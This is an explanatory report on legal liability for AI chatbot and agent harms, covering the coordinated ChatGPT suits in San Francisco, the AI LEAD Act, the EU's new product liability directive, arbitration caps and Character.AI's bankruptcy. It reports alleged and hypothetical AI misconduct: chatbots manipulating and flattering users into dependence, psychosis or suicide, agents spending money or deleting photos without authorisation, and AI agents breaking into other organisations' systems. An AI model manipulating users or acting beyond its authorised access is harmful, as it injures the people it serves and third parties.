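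AB 316 still lets a provider dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or blame another person's conduct. A court would probably have been sceptical of the autonomy defence even without AB 316, since a chatbot has no legal personality or money of its own. The law is more useful against a subtler version of the defence, in which a company argues that unpredictable behaviour can't be a design defect because no engineer chose it.

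### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

Most of the private suits against OpenAI are now coordinated in one California proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. Under coordination, one judge handles the shared evidence and legal questions, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026), dated 3 February, brought together 12 cases and paused them until a judge could take over. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The Raines had sued more than two months before most of the others and risked losing that head start.

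The plaintiffs' lawyers originally asked to coordinate eight cases. Five concern deaths, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 years old, so age checks and parental alerts would not have helped the three adults. Living users brought the other three cases, alleging psychological harm.

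One of the adults was Zane Shamblin, 23, whose parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). Their case depends more on showing that GPT-4o's design was dangerous for adults, who are legally free to have conversations a parent might stop a child from having.

Most of the coordinated suits combine claims of strict liability, negligence and wrongful death. Four of the original eight also claim negligence per se, under which breaking a law meant to protect people can count as carelessness. The lawyers cite California's criminal laws on involuntary manslaughter and aiding suicide. With this approach, they would not have to argue about what a reasonable chatbot company does, but they would have to show that OpenAI broke a law written with human offenders in mind.

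In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft among the defendants. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

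Some of the newest plaintiffs sued in mid-October, the same week as eight state attorneys general. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists four new private suits in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, who lived in Lebanon. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works filed two others, alleging that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. In a separate federal class action, plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data.

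As of early December 2026, Schulman does not appear to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product or set a trial date. His ruling on the product question would affect all 33 suits but would not end them, because the plaintiffs could still try to prove negligence if he decided that ChatGPT is a service.

### What the social media trials suggest

The closest comparable case a jury has decided was about social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and failing to warn about them. It awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. Half of that was punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. The jury put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube. Both companies said they would appeal.

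The plaintiff won without strict liability. The judge had rejected the product liability claims before trial but allowed the negligence claim, which focused on features such as endless scrolling. OpenAI could therefore still lose a negligence claim even if a court accepts its argument that ChatGPT is a service. The families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but if they can document internal warnings and rushed safety tests, they will have the kind of evidence that persuades juries.

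The Los Angeles case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. Thousands of other plaintiffs have sued social media companies, and the verdict does not bind their juries. If 2,000 of them each won $6 million, the total would be $12 billion, but results could differ greatly depending on each plaintiff's circumstances. When a lawyer asked to combine the next two trials, one of Meta's lawyers called them "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

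The parties in those trials still contest causation. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports a dispute over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. OpenAI will probably seek similar evidence about its users' families, so parents who sue may have to expose painful parts of their lives.

Chatbot cases differ from social media cases in one way that helps plaintiffs and another that helps the company. Meta can blame other users for much of what appears on Instagram, but OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies, which helps the families suing OpenAI. However, those families rely heavily on what ChatGPT wrote, so it is harder for them to separate their argument about design from the argument about speech. A plaintiff suing Meta can criticise endless scrolling without mentioning any particular post.

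### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill describes AI systems as products and would let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and individuals sue developers in federal court.

Under the bill, a plaintiff could win on any of four grounds: careless design, careless instructions or warnings, a broken express promise, or a defective condition that made the system unreasonably dangerous. The first two require proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care, so they would help plaintiffs less than strict liability does, but the wording of the fourth does not mention care. A firm that deploys another company's model could also be liable if it substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it.

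The bill would override state laws only where they conflict with it, and states could keep stronger protections. It would mainly help families by settling whether a chatbot is a product or a service, a dispute that can take years and end differently in each state. Families would still have to prove causation, and a company could still raise a First Amendment defense, which no statute can override. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December 2026, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

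## What does the EU's new product liability law change?

American courts still disagree about whether a chatbot is a product, but EU legislators have largely settled the question. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harms caused by defective products, and it counts software as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, so no court has applied it yet.

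Suppose that Ana's AI companion came onto the EU market in 2024 and that its provider moves it to a new AI model in February 2027. The new version flatters her, discourages her from seeing friends and keeps her talking through the night. By the summer she has stopped working, and a psychiatrist diagnoses depression. She wants compensation for her treatment, lost earnings and suffering.

### Which products the law covers

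The directive applies to products that a company first supplies or puts into use in the EU after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products. In the original text, the directive applied "after 9 December" and the old rules covered only products launched before that date, so neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

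It is harder to say when Ana's companion went on sale than when a kettle did, because the companion is a single system that thousands of people share and that its provider keeps changing. The directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new danger, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

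Ana would argue that the new model did both. The provider might reply that it had foreseen regular model changes in its 2024 risk assessment. It is also unclear whether each new subscription to an online service counts as a new product. If it does, the new law protects anyone who subscribes after 8 December, even if the companion itself is older.

The directive covers software whether people install it or use it over the internet, and whether or not they pay. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a provider builds its companion on a volunteer project's open model, the provider, not the volunteers, is liable for the model's defects.

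### Who is liable

Ana can claim from the manufacturer even if she has no contract with it. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or puts their own name or trademark on it. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a report on a French AI news site, this includes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand. The company cannot refuse an injured customer's claim on the ground that another firm trained the model.

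The developer of the underlying model may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component. Ana would have to show that the model was defective and that this made the companion defective. The developer can escape liability if the fault lay in the provider's design or instructions, for example if the provider set up a sound model to keep users talking even when this harmed them. If both firms are liable, Ana can collect the full amount from either one, and the firms can divide it between themselves.

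If the companion's provider is outside the EU, as many are, Ana can also claim from the company that imported the product or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. An app that an American company sells directly to Europeans may have neither. But the AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, so Ana might be able to claim from that developer's representative if the model was defective.

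Ana can hold an app store liable only as a last resort. A distributor is liable if she asks it to identify a responsible firm in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. The same rule applies to an online marketplace only if it presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was the supplier.

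### Which losses count

The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the recitals, the damage must affect the person's general health and be serious enough that it could require treatment, and a medical professional must certify it. Ana's depression qualifies, but the mourning that many Replika users described in 2023 would not without a diagnosis.

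The manufacturer must pay for all financial losses that follow from the injury. It must also pay for pain and suffering if national law allows compensation for them. Suppose Ana spends 2,700 euros on therapy and loses 4,300 euros in earnings, and a court awards 5,000 euros for her suffering. Her claim is worth 12,000 euros, while a refund of her subscription for those months would be less than 100 euros.

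Property damage also counts, except damage to the defective product itself or to things the owner uses only for work. The old law made claimants bear the first 500 euros of property damage. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian developer's guide to the law, that the new law removes this deduction.

People can now also claim for destroyed or corrupted data, but only if they do not use the data for work at all. If an agent wiped a photographer's drive of client and family pictures, the photographer could claim only the cost of restoring the family pictures. If a free backup existed, there would normally be no financial loss to compensate. The directive has no method for valuing photographs that nobody can restore.

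The directive would not cover Ben's loss even if he lived in Germany and could prove that his agent had a serious defect. The agent spent his money on a ticket he did not want, but it did not injure him or damage his property or data. His loss is purely economic, and the recitals exclude such losses, along with privacy violations and discrimination. Ana can claim her lost earnings because they result from an illness. Ben would have to rely on contract law or other national rules, which the directive leaves in place.

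### When a changing system is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers what the public at large may expect, not what Ana personally hoped for. This standard resembles California's consumer-expectations test, and the directive does not require the claimant to propose a safer design.

Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product and how people could be expected to use it. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A provider that knows teenagers use its companion therefore cannot rely entirely on a rule that bans them.

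Courts must also consider the specific needs of the product's intended users. This could help Ana a great deal, because if the provider advertises its companion to lonely people, the companion has to be reasonably safe for them.

A court must also consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after its release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The court also judges the product by the standards at the time it left the manufacturer's control. A companion that runs on the provider's servers stays under the provider's control, so the provider has to keep up as safety standards rise.

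A warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, so a notice that the companion "may cause emotional dependence" will not protect the provider if the companion is defective. However, a later improvement does not prove that the earlier version was defective. If the provider withdraws the February update in September, Ana can use the withdrawal as evidence, but she will need other evidence too.

Ana could also argue that the companion broke the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. It is unclear whether courts will treat the ban as a product safety requirement. If they do, people with a diagnosed injury will be able to claim indirectly for a breach of the AI Act.

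### Getting evidence from the provider

Ana has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them. She has her conversations and her medical records, while the provider has the test results, the complaints from other users and the reasons for the February update.

If Ana presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the provider to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The provider may have to compile new documents from its data and present technical material in an understandable form. It may also have to disclose trade secrets, but the court can restrict who sees them. The order must be necessary and proportionate, so Ana could probably get the safety tests for one update but not the company's entire email archive.

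The duty applies to defendants, so if Ana sues only the provider, the directive does not help her get documents from the model's developer. She may do better to sue both, although she risks paying the developer's legal costs if her claim against it fails. The provider can also ask her for evidence, which could include her medical history and her conversations with other chatbots.

### What a court can presume

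If the provider does not disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the companion was defective. It must also presume this if Ana shows that an obvious malfunction caused her injury during normal use. The example in the recitals is a glass bottle that explodes. The defect in a companion that encourages dependence is rarely so obvious, since the companion may seem to be working well.

Once Ana has established a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused her injury if it typically causes injuries of that kind. Judges will decide what is typical mainly by looking at similar cases, and there are none yet for AI companions.

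A more promising presumption for Ana applies if technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure. She then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and Ana would not have to explain how the AI system works to show that her case is difficult. The International Bar Association article *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive* predicts that courts will apply the presumption in most software cases.

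Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the February update caused Ana's depression. In a country whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability, Ana would lose without the presumption. With the presumption, 60% should be enough to count as likely, and the provider would have to disprove the link. The provider could point to an earlier illness, a recent bereavement or messages showing that Ana had withdrawn from her friends before February.

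The provider could also dispute that the case is excessively difficult, arguing that the chat history is complete and that a psychiatrist can assess it without understanding the model. How much the new rules help people like Ana will depend largely on how strictly courts apply this condition.

### Defences, time limits and contract terms

Manufacturers of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. This defence does not apply if the defect results from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Companion providers control everything that runs on their own servers, so they will seldom be able to use the defence.

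A provider can also avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so the provider's own ignorance is no excuse. It includes knowledge that emerges while the provider still controls the product.

Nobody can predict exactly what a language model will write in a given reply, as the provider might argue, but the model's general tendencies are easier to discover. De Freitas and two colleagues found the manipulative farewells on companion apps through automated conversations, and a provider could run a similar test before every update. The defence would be more convincing if the harm appeared only after many months of use and no earlier study had pointed to it.

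The provider cannot reduce its liability by blaming a third party, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness in its software. But its liability can be reduced if the injured person was also at fault. If a court decided that Ana was 20% responsible because she had ignored her doctor's advice, it could reduce her compensation from 12,000 euros to 9,600.

Ana has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about her injury, the defect and the identity of a liable company. Her right to compensation also normally ends 10 years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts this longer period, but an ordinary update does not. A defective update to an AI companion released 12 years earlier could therefore injure someone whose claim had already expired, unless courts decide that each subscription has its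 own starting date.

The provider's terms cannot exclude or limit this liability. A clause that caps damages at one month's fee may matter in a contract claim like Ben's, but it has no effect on Ana's claim for her injury. Member states cannot cap this liability either. Consumer bodies can also bring these claims as representative actions.

### Is a chatbot's answer a product or only information?

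The biggest uncertainty comes from a recital confirming that AI systems are products but information is not, so strict liability does not cover the contents of an e-book or media file. Both statements seem to apply to a chatbot, because it is an AI system that produces text.

The 2022 draft excluded only a program's source code, which it described as pure information, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The final version excludes information in general, which brought the text closer to *VI v KRONE*, a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021 under the old directive.

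The case began on 31 December 2016, when the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* published a health tip that recommended a horseradish treatment but gave its duration in hours instead of minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction, according to *VI v KRONE* (2021), a summary by the London barristers' chambers 2TG. She sued the publisher and lost twice. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether a newspaper containing a wrong health tip could be a defective product.

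The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the article could not make the publisher or printer liable without fault, according to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). Lakshmisri's *Consumer protection inaccurate article in newspaper is not defective product*, a law firm's note, sets out the reasoning. The newspaper was only the medium for the advice, which was not one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics and did not concern how to use it. The paper and ink were fine, so the product had no defect.

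A provider would argue that a chatbot's answer is just like the horseradish tip. The app is the medium, it works as intended, and the user is harmed by acting on what they read. If a publisher is not strictly liable for a wrong dose in an e-book, it would be odd to hold a chatbot provider strictly liable for the same sentence. The provider could add that strict liability for information would discourage companies from answering medical questions, including those they usually answer well.

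An injured user would reply that the newspaper analogy fails because a chatbot's answers come from the way its developer trained and configured it, whereas paper and ink do not determine the advice printed in a newspaper. Answering is the product's main function, so it is hard to separate the answers from its inherent characteristics. According to the recital, software can also cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot executes its software by generating text. On this reading, the exclusion for media files and e-books would cover finished works that someone stores and distributes, not replies generated for one person.

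The directive's articles slightly favour the user. They define software as a product, with no exception for information, and they require courts to consider how a product learns. A recital can guide a court's interpretation but cannot override an article. Even so, the reference to AI systems would still serve a purpose if chatbot output were excluded, because the law would cover the software in cars, robots and medical devices.

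The result may depend on the kind of harm.

| Harm | If courts treat a chatbot's output as information | If courts treat it as the product's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives one user a wrong dose of medicine | Not covered | Covered, if the chatbot was less safe than people may expect |
| A companion's conversations over several months cause a diagnosed illness | Doubtful, unless the user can blame a feature such as missing usage limits | Covered, if the user proves a defect and causation |
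| An agent deletes private photographs | Covered, because the agent acted and did not merely inform | Covered |

The wrong-dose case is closest to *KRONE*. Courthouse News quotes the court's conclusion that the old directive did not cover advice that "concerns the use of another physical item". Medicine is another physical item, like the horseradish in *KRONE*. Ana has the better argument because she became ill from using the companion itself, not from following its advice about something else. Her argument would be stronger if it focused on patterns the provider could have changed, such as constant flattery and late-night messages, rather than on any particular sentence.

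*Product Liability for Information products?*, a commentary in the *European Review of Private Law*, agrees with the result of the judgment but not with all of the court's arguments. A national court hearing a case about a chatbot can ask the Court of Justice to interpret the new directive. Since someone first has to be injured and sue, an answer is probably several years away.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

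Germany has already updated its product liability law. According to Januschewsky, the German parliament, the Bundestag, passed the new law on 8 October 2026, as scheduled (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it is the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989 and covers apps, cloud services and AI systems.

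Austria is late. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October, and the consultation ended on 12 November. By 4 December, Januschewsky could find no government bill on the parliament's website. No complete count of the other member states appears to be available yet.

A delay matters to injured users because a directive does not normally bind private companies until a state has turned it into national law. If Ana lived in Austria and the new act were not in force, she would have to sue under the old one. Austrian judges would have to interpret the old act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allowed. Ana could also try to claim compensation from the Austrian state for its delay, but recovering 12,000 euros that way would be slow and uncertain.

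National laws will also differ on whether they allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The directive allows it unless a state removes it. Finland and Luxembourg have traditionally refused it for all products, while Spain has refused it for food and medicines, and France for products made from the human body. Germany has traditionally allowed it for most products. States must notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026 if they want to keep their existing exceptions, and the Commission does not appear to have published a list.

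A state can also introduce a new exception that removes the defence for a specific category of products, such as AI companions, if the exception is proportionate and serves the public interest. It would have to notify the Commission and wait up to six months. Without such an exception, a user could be compensated for an undiscoverable defect in Finland but not for the same defect in Germany.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

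In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the new product liability rules. The directive aimed to make carelessness easier to prove in claims involving AI systems, but it would not have introduced strict liability.

The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, a category defined in the AI Act that covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Courts would also have presumed that a company's carelessness had caused the AI system's harmful output. The claimant would first have had to prove the carelessness, show that it had probably influenced the output, and prove that the output had caused the damage. The company could then have tried to rebut the presumption.

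This proposal could have covered losses that the product liability directive excludes, such as those from discrimination by a hiring system. It might also have helped someone in Ben's position, but only in some countries, because it would not have changed national rules on purely financial losses. French law generally allows claims for such losses when they are caused by carelessness, while German law usually does not. Ben's agent probably would not have counted as high-risk, so he could not have used the proposal's disclosure rules.

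The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive. The debate resumed in autumn 2026, after AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. On 22 October the European Parliament discussed whether AI companies should be liable for such harm, and the parties that normally support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

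Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI systems to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. She wants a new law that also covers harm during testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that parts of it are not yet in force. She thinks Europe needs less regulation.

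*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, a podcast interview (Jahangir, 2026), reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. But the centre-right is divided. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German centre-right MEP, was among those who saw gaps in the law.

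The new product liability directive already treats software much like a phone charger when it injures someone, so Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds. Her point about testing is stronger, because a manufacturer is not liable under the directive if it proves that it had not yet supplied the product or put it into service. A company could try this defence if an unreleased model caused harm. Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, so a business hacked by an agent would have to rely on national law.

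Kokalari's argument leaves open how victims would be compensated, since the AI Act does not entitle them to any money. Reviving the 2022 text would only partly solve this, because claimants would still have to prove the company was careless. Only the Commission can formally propose a new law, and Virkkunen's comments suggest it does not plan to do so soon.

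## What keeps a valid claim from being paid?

The provider's terms may limit how much a user can recover, the evidence may be on the provider's servers, and a lawsuit may cost more than the user could win. Even if the user wins, the provider may have neither the insurance nor the money to pay.

### Arbitration clauses and liability caps

In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the court, usually with almost no right of appeal. OpenAI's January 2026 terms for US users send most disputes to arbitration and ban class actions. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and they can still use small claims court. Anthropic's October 2025 consumer terms have no arbitration clause and send disputes to the courts in San Francisco.

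Both companies cap damages. OpenAI's limit is the greater of 100 dollars and what the user paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's formula is the same but counts only six months. If Ben paid 20 dollars a month for his agent, he could recover at most 240 dollars under OpenAI's terms and 120 under Anthropic's, although he lost 1,400.

American courts usually enforce contract terms that cap a company's liability for purely financial losses. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2025, however, that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury. Consumers also cannot waive their rights under one of the state's main consumer statutes. Caps are much weaker against claims for physical injury, because courts generally don't let a seller use standard terms to escape strict liability for a defective product. OpenAI nevertheless cited its limitation of liability in its answer to the Raines' suit.

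Character.AI's terms also include an arbitration clause. Doe (2025), a Texas mother who brought a product liability suit against the company, told a Senate subcommittee that it had forced her family's case into arbitration. She said the company relied on terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. The company has denied ever offering her that amount.

A minor can usually cancel a contract before or soon after turning 18, which should cancel the arbitration clause too. But a provider may argue that a teenager who keeps using the account has kept the contract.

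When a user dies, the terms they accepted, including any arbitration clause, normally apply to the estate's claim for what the user suffered. Whether those terms also apply to the relatives' own claim for wrongful death depends on the state. Texas courts treat that claim as derived from the dead person's rights, so the arbitration clause applies. California courts generally let relatives who signed nothing go to court, except in medical malpractice cases.

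European consumers have much better protection. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes limits on liability for death or injury, inappropriate limits on remedies for poor performance, and clauses that force consumers into arbitration. Judges must consider whether a term is unfair even if the consumer does not raise the issue. They generally cannot rewrite an unfair liability cap to make it reasonable, so a provider that sets its cap too low risks having none. In the UK, an arbitration clause is automatically unfair for consumer claims of up to £5,000.

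### Who holds the evidence

Even the user's own conversations can be hard to get from the provider. A living user can download their chat history, but a parent whose child has died may not know the password. Garcia (2025) told the Senate subcommittee that Character Technologies had withheld her son's last messages as confidential trade secrets. The company disputed this. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, alleges that OpenAI refused to provide his full conversations with ChatGPT. Adams never had an account, so her estate could not request the records as a customer.

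Chat logs can also disappear. OpenAI normally erases chats within about 30 days after a user deletes them, so a user who deletes embarrassing conversations may destroy the best evidence in the case. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered the company to keep deleted chats, but that duty ended in September. A lawyer's letter asking the provider to preserve records helps, because a company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence. In federal court, however, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive the other side of them.

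Even a complete log shows only what the chatbot wrote. To test whether a safer design would have produced a different reply, an expert needs the same model, its hidden instructions, the safety filters in use that day and any information the system had stored about the user. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the families who blame that model can run such a test only if OpenAI preserved the whole system.

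### Claims too small to bring

If Ana stays with her faulty companion, the provider owes her 18 euros. In Germany, the court fee for a claim that small is about 120 euros, which the loser pays. She would need an 87% chance of winning to break even, and more once the provider's legal costs are included. If she leaves, her claim is worth 150 euros and the chance she needs falls to 44%. Ben's claim is easier to bring because a Californian can file a 1,400-dollar claim in small claims court for about 30 dollars without a lawyer, though the cap on damages might still apply.

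Class actions exist because few people sue alone over small sums. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner wrote that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". But in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax, the Supreme Court ruled that federal arbitration law overrides state rules against class-action waivers. A provider can therefore usually stop its American customers from suing as a group by including an arbitration clause with a class-action waiver in its terms.

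Lawyers responded with mass arbitration, in which thousands of people file the same claim separately. Companies often promise to pay most of the arbitration fees, which can exceed the value of the claims. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers, with fees of $1,900 each, or about $9.5 million in total. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 demands.

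OpenAI's terms contain a defence against mass arbitration. If 25 or more people bring similar claims through the same lawyers, the arbitration service groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. At DoorDash's rate of 1,900 dollars per case, 10,000 separate claims would cost OpenAI 19 million dollars in fees, while 200 batches would cost 380,000. If each claim was worth 60 dollars, paying them all in full would cost 600,000 dollars. That is far less than the fees for separate claims but more than the fees for batches, so with batching OpenAI could afford to contest the claims instead of paying them.

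A court may refuse to enforce mass arbitration rules that are too one-sided. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected the rules that Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, had imposed on ticket buyers, partly because decisions in a few cases would bind people who had not taken part in them.

### Insurance that excludes AI

Liability insurance can pay an injured person when the company cannot, but insurers have begun to withdraw this cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at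 that time.

Insurers worry that a single faulty model could injure thousands of customers at once. They can absorb one large loss more easily than 10,000 related ones, and they have little claims history to price from. Some specialist insurers sell AI cover, but a small companion provider doesn't have to buy it.

Large developers also have too little insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Sixty death claims at $5 million each would use up the higher figure. OpenAI could pay further claims from its own funds, but if a small provider's policy excludes a claim, the victim may have to compete with other creditors, such as landlords and cloud companies, for whatever money the provider has left.

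### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. The filing automatically paused most private lawsuits against the company.

The company told the court that its high costs, together with possible litigation liabilities and "regulatory engagement", had left it unable to generate enough cash. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, as blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

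Character.AI spent 56.1 million dollars on computing and 19.7 million on staff between January and August 2026, or about 9.5 million a month. The news site 404 Media took these figures from Adams's court declaration, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats them. The company's revenue had never exceeded 5.3 million a month, so it would have been losing money even without lawsuits. But legal pressure may also have reduced its revenue or discouraged investors, and the reported figures do not separate these effects.

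Character Technologies asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney opened the sale with an offer of 20 million dollars for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. In a sale of this kind, the buyer gets the assets free of those claims, and people with claims against the old company share the money the buyer paid.

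Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general reserved the right to challenge any sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General, they pointed out that Character.AI had restricted minors' access voluntarily, so a new owner could lift the restrictions. They also set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule objections to the bidding rules, and he approved the rules on 4 November. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract published the next day contained none of the nine conditions.

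On 14 November Character Technologies chose a second opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was one day old and offered 10 million dollars for the app and nearly everything else outside Disney's licence. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Shannon made it reveal the name. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

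The contract of 16 November matters most to injured users. It required a court finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). With that finding, a family harmed in 2025 could not claim from the new owner, even if it ran the same characters on the same models.

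The auction, set for 1 December, raised the price. Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than 32 million dollars in cash and other consideration, and Disney won its licence for 20 million, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part of the platform bid is 24.7 million dollars, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Shannon had planned to consider both sales on 3 and 4 December, but the hearing moved to 7 and 8 December, and as of 5 December he had approved neither sale.

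The company says adults' chats will move to the buyer so those users can keep using their accounts, but minors' accounts and data will not. The attorneys general say 2.1 million of the 21 million American accounts with chat histories belong to minors, and they also want the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) supports pausing the sale because deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model learned from them.

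Deletion could hurt the same children if they sue, because their chats and the old models are evidence. The court could avoid this conflict by ordering that a sealed copy be kept for use only in litigation.

### Where injured users rank

Creditors do not share a bankrupt company's money equally. PwC gives the usual order in Chapter 11.

| Order | Creditors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secured creditors, up to the value of their collateral | A lender with rights over the company's assets |
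| 2 | Administrative creditors | Lawyers and suppliers who work for the company during the bankruptcy |
| 3 | Priority unsecured creditors | Employees owed recent wages, within a limit |
| 4 | General unsecured creditors | Most suppliers and most injured users |

American bankruptcy law gives injury claims priority only when the injury was caused by driving or boating while intoxicated, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin. Section 507 of the Bankruptcy Code, published by GovInfo, also gives priority to consumers who paid in advance for services they never received, up to 3,800 dollars each. A subscriber owed a refund can therefore rank ahead of a parent whose child died. States suing for penalties rank no higher than the parent, because a government's non-tax claims have no special priority, according to Kirkland & Ellis.

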